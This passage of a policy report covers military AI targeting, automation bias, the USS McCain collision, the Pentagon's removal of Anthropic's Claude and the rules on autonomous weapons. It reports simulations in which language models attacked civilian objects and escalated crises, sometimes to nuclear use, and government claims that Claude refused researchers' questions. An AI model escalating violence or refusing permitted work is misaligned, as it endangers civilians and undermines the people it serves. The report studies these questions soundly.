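The best-known claim about very short reviews comes from *'Lavender'* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), an investigation of Israel's war in Gaza for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, described a program called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said that the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. They described a separate system, the Gospel, that recommended buildings to attack.

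The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently examine each target to establish that it meets the conditions in international law and the army's own rules. The army has been more open about the Gospel, which it has presented as a way to produce targets quickly for analysts to confirm.

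No one has independently checked either account. The officers agree on many details, but they are anonymous and may be describing a particular period or unit. The army's denial is narrower than it looks, since a database that cross-references sources and sorts people by the result could do much of what the officers describe. If the officers' numbers are right, one person could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there, and having a human in the loop added hardly any protection. Under the army's account, analysts did a real investigation of each person, which would take more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes per person.

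### Experiments on automation bias

Laboratory studies give some idea of how people use advice that is usually right. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people made targeting decisions with different kinds of software support. Some versions organised the information, while others recommended what to do. The software was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

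Reliable advice made people faster. But when the more reliable software was wrong, people's accuracy fell more if it had made recommendations than if it had only organised the information. The study suggests that software should let people inspect the raw data unless its recommendations are fully reliable. The study had only eighteen participants and nobody's life was at stake, but the task resembles Maven's more closely than most.

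A much larger experiment tested who is most likely to accept bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants had no military training, so the size of the effect might be quite different among targeting officers. Still, the result is a reason to worry about a system that gained 50,000 users in about four months, since many of them must know only a little about it.

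Neither experiment reproduced the conditions of a tired officer working through hundreds of targets under pressure from a superior, so both are probably better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size in a war.

### Tests of language models

Researchers have also tested what language models choose when they make the military decisions themselves. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulated 90 crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acting for the countries involved. The test counted attacks on civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and scored each strike for expected civilian casualties.

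| | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| Average casualty score | 17.6 | 28.4 |

All three models attacked civilian objects, and their average casualty score rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. The gap between the two models in the table is the more useful result for a buyer, because an armed force that swaps one model for another may also change how much civilian harm its software proposes, even if nobody intended that.

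*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an earlier test in which five models played eight imaginary nations. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Human players escalate too, so *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted significantly when the researchers changed details of the scenario.

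All these models are now old, and the researchers used commercial versions, not ones adapted for the armed forces. Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how a military version would behave. The tests also left out the officer who is supposed to reject a bad proposal. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the main weakness of model evaluations in general is that they don't measure how people use AI under stress and within a hierarchy. That seems right, because a model that proposes an unlawful strike one time in 100 could be fairly safe if an alert lawyer reviews its proposals and very dangerous if the lawyer is exhausted, but a test of the model alone would give it the same score in both cases.

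### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training that lets people experience the software's failures for themselves has some of the best evidence behind it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 24 people a program that diagnosed faults in a simulated control system. Those who had seen it fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. By 2017, Patriot's instructors were moving toward this kind of training by showing crews how to question the system's labels. For Maven, instructors could plant outdated sites among the real ones in an exercise and count how many of the outdated sites reviewers approved.

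Showing the software's uncertainty also helped in one good experiment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator with a program that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the program's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence level change from moment to moment. The second group stalled less often and was more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working.

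The same display might not have helped at Minab, where everyone was confident in a record that was wrong. A program that calculated its confidence from that record would also have shown a high score. A reviewer would have found it more useful to see the date when someone last checked the record against a new image than to see a percentage.

A second reviewer's value depends on what they look at. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flying task. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the software hadn't reported. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss unreported problems. Armed forces therefore shouldn't expect much from having a second person review the same file. A reviewer who started with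 current imagery and public sources, without seeing Maven's label, would provide a different kind of check, and the Minab record suggests what such a person could have found. Nobody has published a trial of this kind of review in targeting.

After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Such checks make sense, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Some targeting experts would like automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person looking into any mismatch. But there are no published results for any of these tools. They could also make reviewers even more inclined to assume that the software has already checked the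 target, and a check that draws on the same database as the original target would repeat that database's errors.

No experiment has tested limits on tempo. The case for them rests only on the arithmetic and the general finding that people check less when they are busy. A commander could set a minimum review time per target, which would cap how many targets the force may approve in an hour. With a 20-minute minimum, five reviewers could approve at most 15. Maven could easily enforce this limit by blocking a sixteenth target. But commanders would be tempted to switch the limit off, since a pause can leave an enemy missile launcher free to fire. It would therefore need an exception for urgent threats, and someone would have to check how often officers used it.

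Without logs, it is hard to learn from a mistake, although they can't prevent the first bad strike and are useful only if people read them. When the Pentagon was asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, it said it could not determine whether AI had been involved, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. A useful log would record what the software recommended, how old its data were, how long each reviewer spent on the target and whether anyone changed the result. If the log showed that reviewers had approved 998 of the last 1,000 recommendations, after a median of 15 seconds, their commander would know that the human check had mostly stopped working.

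## Taking software out again: warship controls and one company's AI model

An armed force may decide to remove a program after losing confidence in it or in the company behind it. Removing a program is usually much harder than never installing it. The US Navy faced this problem after a fatal collision involving touch-screen controls, and the Pentagon faced it again in 2026, when it tried to stop using Anthropic's Claude.

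### Why removal is hard

Programs share data. For example, a program that labels aircraft may send its labels to a display, a planning tool and a data link, each built to receive them in a certain format. Engineers who remove the program have to supply the labels some other way or rewrite everything that receives them.

Some functions also have no manual equivalent. Sailors can plot a course on a paper chart, but a pilot can't do the work of the flight computers in a jet that won't fly without them. Where a manual method did exist, the people who knew it may have left. The Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. To return to the old method, it would need another 1,980 people and would have to train most of them.

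Removing a program also means more testing, because engineers tested each connected program with the old one in place. A display that has always received a label might freeze when it gets none. If the removed program fed 12 others, 12 connections change, and the 66 pairs among those 12 programs might now affect each other differently. Safety-critical software may also need new certification, even if the only change is a deletion.

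### The collision of USS John S. McCain

At 5:24 a.m. on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC while overtaking it in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* puts the damage to the destroyer at over $100 million. The Navy's estimate, in Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, is over $223 million.

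The sailors on the bridge controlled the rudder and engines through touch screens at several stations. In a crowded shipping lane, the crew decided to move control of the engines from one station to another. The Maritime Executive reports that someone also moved the steering by mistake, to a station called the lee helm. The helmsman couldn't steer and concluded that the steering had failed, when it was still working from the lee helm's screen.

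The crew's attempts to regain control made things worse. The port and starboard throttles no longer matched, so the engines pushed the ship to one side. Sailors at the emergency steering position (after steering) also briefly turned the rudder to port. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, these errors and the apparent loss of steering brought the destroyer into the tanker's path. The destroyer's crew had not announced the problem by radio, and the tanker's master couldn't reasonably have recognised the danger in time to avoid it.

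Control of the steering could move between stations by accident because the crew was using the system in "backup manual mode". Professional Mariner quotes the investigators' explanation that this mode allowed an "unintentional, unilateral transfer", meaning one station could take over the steering without the other's agreement. The mode was a setting within the same system, and choosing it had removed a safeguard, even though its name suggests less software and more human control.

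The NTSB mainly blamed training, procedures and oversight, as the title of its announcement indicates. It also found, in a list that PassageMaker reprints, that the design of the touch-screen system "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". So the screen contributed to the collision, though a better-trained crew might have coped with it. The ship's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018.

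### What the Navy removed and what it kept

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, starting in summer 2020, about three years after the collision. Professional Mariner describes this as a replacement of the control systems, while Riviera, a maritime news outlet, mentions only the throttles. The narrower description is probably closer to what the Navy meant.

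A sailor can see and feel whether two levers are in the same position, even in the dark or while looking out of the window, so a mismatch like the one on the McCain would be easier to notice than on a screen.

But the lever on a modern destroyer still sends an electrical signal to control software, which adjusts the engines. The Navy removed software from the control that a sailor touches but kept it between that control and the machinery. A fault in that software could still produce the wrong thrust when both levers are set correctly.

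New throttles also don't prevent the first mistake, which was transferring steering to the wrong station. To prevent that, the Navy would have to change how stations transfer control or how it trains crews to transfer it. Naval Safety Command lists the ship's transfer procedures among the failures it found.

Even so, the screen was fairly easy to remove. It had a well-understood mechanical replacement, sailors could learn to use a lever quickly, and the Navy could change one ship at a time, none of which applied to removing Claude.

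### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's demand

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of the dispute. From March 2025 the Pentagon used versions called Claude Gov, made for national security work, and that July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms allowed the use of Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

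In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them on different grounds in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical, because today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He supported partly autonomous weapons and thought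 fully autonomous ones might eventually be vital to national defence.

The Pentagon held that the armed forces decide how to use their software, within the law. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon would be treating Claude as a danger in the first case and as essential in the second.

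### Six months to remove it

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months to phase it out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Hegseth went further and announced that no company doing business with the American military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. Anthropic read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

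Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten defence companies backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work as a precaution and were replacing it. Finding every use was difficult. Contractors had built Claude into some products and used it to help create others, and people can't always tell from a finished program which AI tool helped to write it.

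The war with Iran began the day after the order, so the Pentagon had to replace Claude while relying on it. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites people familiar with the work. They said that analysts fed data from Maven into Claude and other language models to identify possible targets, and that officials often used the technology for the one-page briefs sent up the chain of command. A new model would therefore change what senior officers read, even if the software's interface stayed the same.

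On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start the move, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The six-month deadline passed in late August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 percent of the classified work had been moved and he expected to finish by the end of the month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 5 October, 220 days after the order and more than five weeks past the deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

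Michael said the Maven work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said people were still using Claude in operations against Iran in the last days of September. Both could be right if the late use was mostly outside Maven, or if some Maven users kept the old model after the official switch. Neither account is clearly more reliable, because Michael had an interest in making the move look smooth and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

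Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these systems are "not just plug and play". Seven months is still quick by military standards, and the Navy took longer to begin replacing a throttle. The Pentagon also had rival models available. It didn't replace Claude with human analysts or rule-based software, so the amount of software in the command system hardly changed.

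Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Their feedback is useful, but officers can notice speed and convenience at once, while a new model's mistakes may take months to appear. Drinkall's simulations showed that models differ in how much civilian harm they propose, so any replacement model in a targeting system needs testing, and a war with a political deadline is a bad time to test one.

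### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, which led to two cases with opposite results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the difference. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a sensitive system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers similar harm by "any person".

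Judge Rita Lin ruled on section 3252 in California on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. The claim that Anthropic was a saboteur didn't fit the Pentagon's behaviour, since officials had kept negotiating a contract after the ban and were discussing work with the company's newer model, Mythos. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin permanently blocked the measures, but stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor.

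The appeals court in Washington, D.C., had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation after weighing one company's financial losses against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

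Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the majority's reasons. According to the government's evidence, Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law does require one.

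Some of this evidence looks weak. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government cited repeatedly in California, came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The claim about a military operation is more serious, and it seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

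Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the May hearing, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. She is right that nobody can fully predict a language model, but that is equally true of the models that replaced Claude. This unpredictability therefore better supports limiting what all of them may do than excluding one.

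On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, though three cases are little to base a forecast on.

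The request was still undecided as of the latest reports before December 2026. The Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its contracts under one law, but Lin's injunction still blocked the wider ban. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", a narrower claim than his department had made in October.

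### Whether a supplier should set the limits

Anthropic's restrictions were a form of bounding, but Lin called them "a purely contractual limit" because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used its model. A monitor in Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an officer had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon on a classified network, the company would probably have found out only through a leak.

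A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and this works without anyone monitoring how the model is used. But the refusals are hard to predict. A model might refuse a lawful request in the middle of an operation, or accept a forbidden one if the user described it differently.

One argument for letting a supplier set limits is that it knows its product better. Anthropic had tested Claude and knew more than the Pentagon about how the model fails. Amodei's emails to the Pentagon presented the limits as a judgement about the model, not about military operations. Another argument is that "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and the executive writes some of the rules itself, whereas it can't rewrite a contract alone. AP reported, for instance, that Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

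The strongest objection is that nobody elected Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of technology that the armed forces depend on. Commanders would have to consider each supplier's terms as well as the law and their orders, and those terms could differ between models. A company might also interpret a vague term in its own favour at a critical moment.

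This objection is more convincing against a broad set of restrictions than against two narrow ones. Michael complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be a problem for a defence department. But in Lin's account of the negotiations, the company held out only over autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Michael may have been thinking of the ordinary commercial terms that apply to other contractors.

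Competition weakened the limits more than any argument did, because a buyer who dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another unless they all insist on the same ones. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude on classified systems. It said it had sought similar protections but later had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

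The threat of punishment could discourage companies from insisting on their terms. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the ruling exposes American companies to penalties for refusing Pentagon demands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* agrees that the government could use the same power against other domestic suppliers whose terms conflict with its needs. A company that might lose every customer with a Pentagon contract has much more reason to give in than one that risks losing a single contract.

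The limits applied to weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved, so they didn't stop Claude from helping to identify targets that people then approved. The Pentagon would have stayed within Anthropic's terms even if an officer spent only a few seconds approving each target.

### Models built to be replaced

Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, and the Pentagon now wants several. Buying several won't make them interchangeable, though, if each connects to Maven and presents results differently.

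In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) are concerned that a supplier can influence military decisions without giving orders, by changing its terms, updating the model or threatening to withdraw it. They propose making AI models easier to swap by treating each one as a replaceable part of a system that the state owns.

Data would enter through a layer that records its source and uncertainty. One or more commercial models would then analyse it and put their results into a common format. State-owned software would choose a model for each task, check the results against the state's rules, and switch to another model or a reduced service if one became unavailable. An authorised person would have to approve any important action, and a log would record which model and version had produced the advice.

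Wei and Shu argue that a system's design has to preserve human authority, and that having a person somewhere in the chain isn't enough. Outputs must be contestable, so that staff can reject one without halting the work. Each output must be traceable to a particular model, version, set of data and set of rules. No output may execute itself, so a model could recommend a strike but couldn't send the command that starts one. Doubtful or high-stakes cases would go automatically to a more senior reviewer.

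The ban on self-execution is the strongest part, because engineers can enforce it by giving the model no connection to a weapon. Contestability is weaker, because the people who reviewed the school in Minab could presumably have rejected it as a target, but they all trusted the same outdated record. Traceability might have helped them more if it had shown them how old that record was.

A common format also doesn't make two models behave alike. Suppose the system shows reviewers every label that a model gives with more than 90 percent confidence. If the old model was right about 95 percent of these labels and its overconfident replacement is right about only 80 percent, the number of wrong labels in every 1,000 would rise from 50 to 200, though nothing on the screen would look different. The design makes retesting easier to organise, but engineers would still have to measure each model's errors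 and reset the threshold before every swap.

The design would have settled the Anthropic dispute in the Pentagon's favour. Wei and Shu want the state to control refusals and restrictions on use, and to be able to send a task elsewhere when a model declines it. This would protect commanders from a supplier's sudden change of mind, but it would also remove most of a supplier's power to limit how the state uses its model.

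Nobody appears to have tested it. Wei and Shu call their argument "conceptual rather than experimental", and they keep the internal methods secret, so other engineers couldn't build and test the full version from the paper. The Pentagon's move away from Claude tested only how hard it is to replace a model in a system that wasn't designed to have its model replaced.

Buyers would do well to ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. An armed force could find out by switching off its main AI model without warning during an exercise, then measuring how long staff took to resume work and how many more mistakes they made.

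## Written limits on autonomous weapons: the Pentagon directive and the Geneva talks

Anthropic refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, but American policy has never banned them. The main American limits are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It sets conditions for designing, testing, approving and using such weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Governments meeting in Geneva have discussed for more than a decade whether international law should go further.

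### What counts as autonomous

The Department of Defense classes a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets on its own, even when a person supervises it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find targets, track them, choose when to fire and home in on them by itself, but it is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single target. A model of tank does not qualify, so a weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator picks "those four tanks on the bridge" and autonomous if the operator picks "any tank of this model", even if the sensors and software are identical.

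The classification also depends on the crew's intention. A missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that its seeker will detect only the chosen targets. It remains semi-autonomous even if it hits a bus that drives into view during the flight.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. Its glossary defines 17 terms, but not this phrase. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's gun firing at a missile needs a different kind of supervision from a drone hunting trucks. But without a definition, it's hard to show that a weapon has failed the standard.

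The phrase also allows a person to exercise judgment in advance. A commander might study an area, decide that any missile launcher there is a lawful target and send a weapon to look for one. That commander has used judgment, though nobody will see the launcher before the weapon hits it. This standard is much looser than requiring a human in the loop.

Other governments use different terms from the Pentagon's "human judgment". The Cove, an Australian Army site, compares Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with the "meaningful human control" that 42 states called for in September 2025. "Control" suggests that a person can still affect the weapon during the attack, whereas "judgment" may end at launch. But wider British guidance also uses "meaningful human control", so a government's choice of phrase doesn't reliably show how strict it is.

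### A limit on time and place

The directive requires a weapon to keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or consult its operator. It gives no figures for the time or area, so a commander who intended a weapon to search a whole province for a week could comply.

A tight limit can still do a lot of good. Consider a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack and then dives into it. Suppose it flies at 100 kilometres an hour and searches a strip one kilometre wide, so that it covers 100 square kilometres in an hour. Each square kilometre contains two civilian trucks, and the software mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a missile launcher. If it finds no real launcher first, the expected number of false matches is

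100 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.2,

which means about an 18 percent chance of at least one, if the errors are independent. With a limit of 15 minutes, the expected number falls to 0.05 and the chance to about 5 percent. The software is no more accurate, but it comes across fewer trucks. The commander's picture of the area is also fresher. The price is that the munition has less time to find a real launcher.

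### Testing without a pass mark

Developers must test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must also follow MIL-STD-882E, the safety standard that grades software by how much it controls. If they change a weapon after its first operational tests, testers must check that its critical safety features still work. Before the armed forces field a weapon that requires senior approval, its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

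The Pentagon directive sets no maximum error rate. Developers have to reduce the risk of unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and a senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. By contrast, nuclear weapon designers have had to meet a numerical limit since 1968.

The checks also depend on people to carry them out. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's responsible AI policy, but a GAO survey suggests that compliance is patchy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO asked officials about 10 of more than 300 military AI projects.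 Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the policy's tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Some of those projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey doesn't measure compliance with Directive 3000.09. But the unit that helps teach the policy had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

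### Senior approval and the exemptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. Before development, they are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (currently Emil Michael) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon stays within its limits of time and area, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

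A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The directive doesn't specify how much change is substantial, so engineers who might retrain a machine-learning model every month may not know when it needs new approvals. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review if there is an urgent military need.

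Outsiders know very little about how strict the reviews are. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), Congress's research service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through one, and a Pentagon official declined in January 2023 to comment on individual weapons. Programmes may have avoided the review by building semi-autonomous weapons, or the Pentagon may only have kept the results to itself. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the 2023 revision, which added a flow chart and a working group to help officials, had made the review a procedure that programmes could complete.

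The directive doesn't cover mines, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or any system that isn't a weapon. That last exclusion probably applies to Maven, as long as it only recommends targets. The directive also excludes cyber weapons because other policies govern them, as Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023).

Other weapons must meet the design and testing rules but can skip the senior review. These include all semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base, a crewed ship or a drone by hitting incoming equipment. Jammers and similar non-lethal devices are also exempt from the review if they affect only equipment. Aegis and Patriot seem to fit the exemption for supervised defensive weapons, though a Patriot battery in automatic mode shot down a US Navy jet in 2003.

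The Pentagon has also been speeding up its other reviews. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth asked lawyers to finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

### One munition, with and without approval

Suppose the loitering munition from the earlier example sends its operator a picture of each possible launcher and attacks only the one the operator selects. It is then semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review. The operator might notice that a supposed launcher is a fuel truck if the picture is clear and there is time to study it.

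Then the enemy starts jamming the radio link, and the munition can no longer send pictures. Its owners therefore want it to attack without an operator's approval. An update adds a mode in which it may hit any vehicle that matches its stored profile of a launcher, inside an area 10 kilometres square, for up to an hour. The munition is now autonomous because the profile describes a type of target rather than a specific group. The exemption for local defence doesn't apply because the munition is seeking out targets, not defending anything.

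The new version needs both rounds of approval even if crews would use the new mode only as a backup, because the directive covers weapons that have both modes. Regional commanders must also make sure that nobody adds the new mode to the munition in the field without approval.

An intermediate case is harder to classify. An operator selects a column of three launchers from a photograph taken ten minutes ago, and the munition flies out to find it. This is nominally semi-autonomous, because a particular column is a specific target group. But at 40 kilometres an hour the column could already be more than 6 kilometres away, and the software must identify which vehicles are the ones in the photograph. The older the photograph, the more this resembles the version that attacks without an operator's approval. The directive gives no age at which the classification changes.

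### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the new version to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of adopting AI faster. The policy also calls for AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it.

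The same memorandum aims to stop any company from blocking the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. If officials enforce this, suppliers will have less power to impose limits like Anthropic's, and the directive will matter more.

No public sign of a new directive had appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, since it didn't publish its revised targeting doctrine in April either. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to the rules.

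In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the human-judgment standard into law and describe it in more detail. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and switch to manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures and near misses.

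The committee does not oppose these weapons, and it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves the details to the department. A law would be harder to undo than a directive, which the executive can rewrite alone. Senator Jack Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the Senate committee from January after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

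### Whether targeting software is a weapon

The order to revise the directive started an argument about what it should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system does, yet people still apply it mainly to drones and missiles. Software that directs hundreds of drones may soon choose the targets and assign a drone to each. The analysis therefore proposes that the definition include any software that can select and engage targets without a person, even if it is not inside a munition.

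The proposal would close a gap that could let targeting software escape review. A program might pick a building and send the coordinates to a missile that simply flies to them. An inspector who looked only at the missile would find nothing autonomous about it, and might not regard the program as a weapon.

But CSIS also includes any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This would cover far more than software that selects and engages targets. A program that summarises intelligence can lead to a kill, as can one that schedules fuel deliveries. Senior officials couldn't review them all, so the narrower wording is better. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions while keeping their structure.

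### The autonomous warfare command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* links the command to a shift from expensive conventional weapons to cheap autonomous ones.

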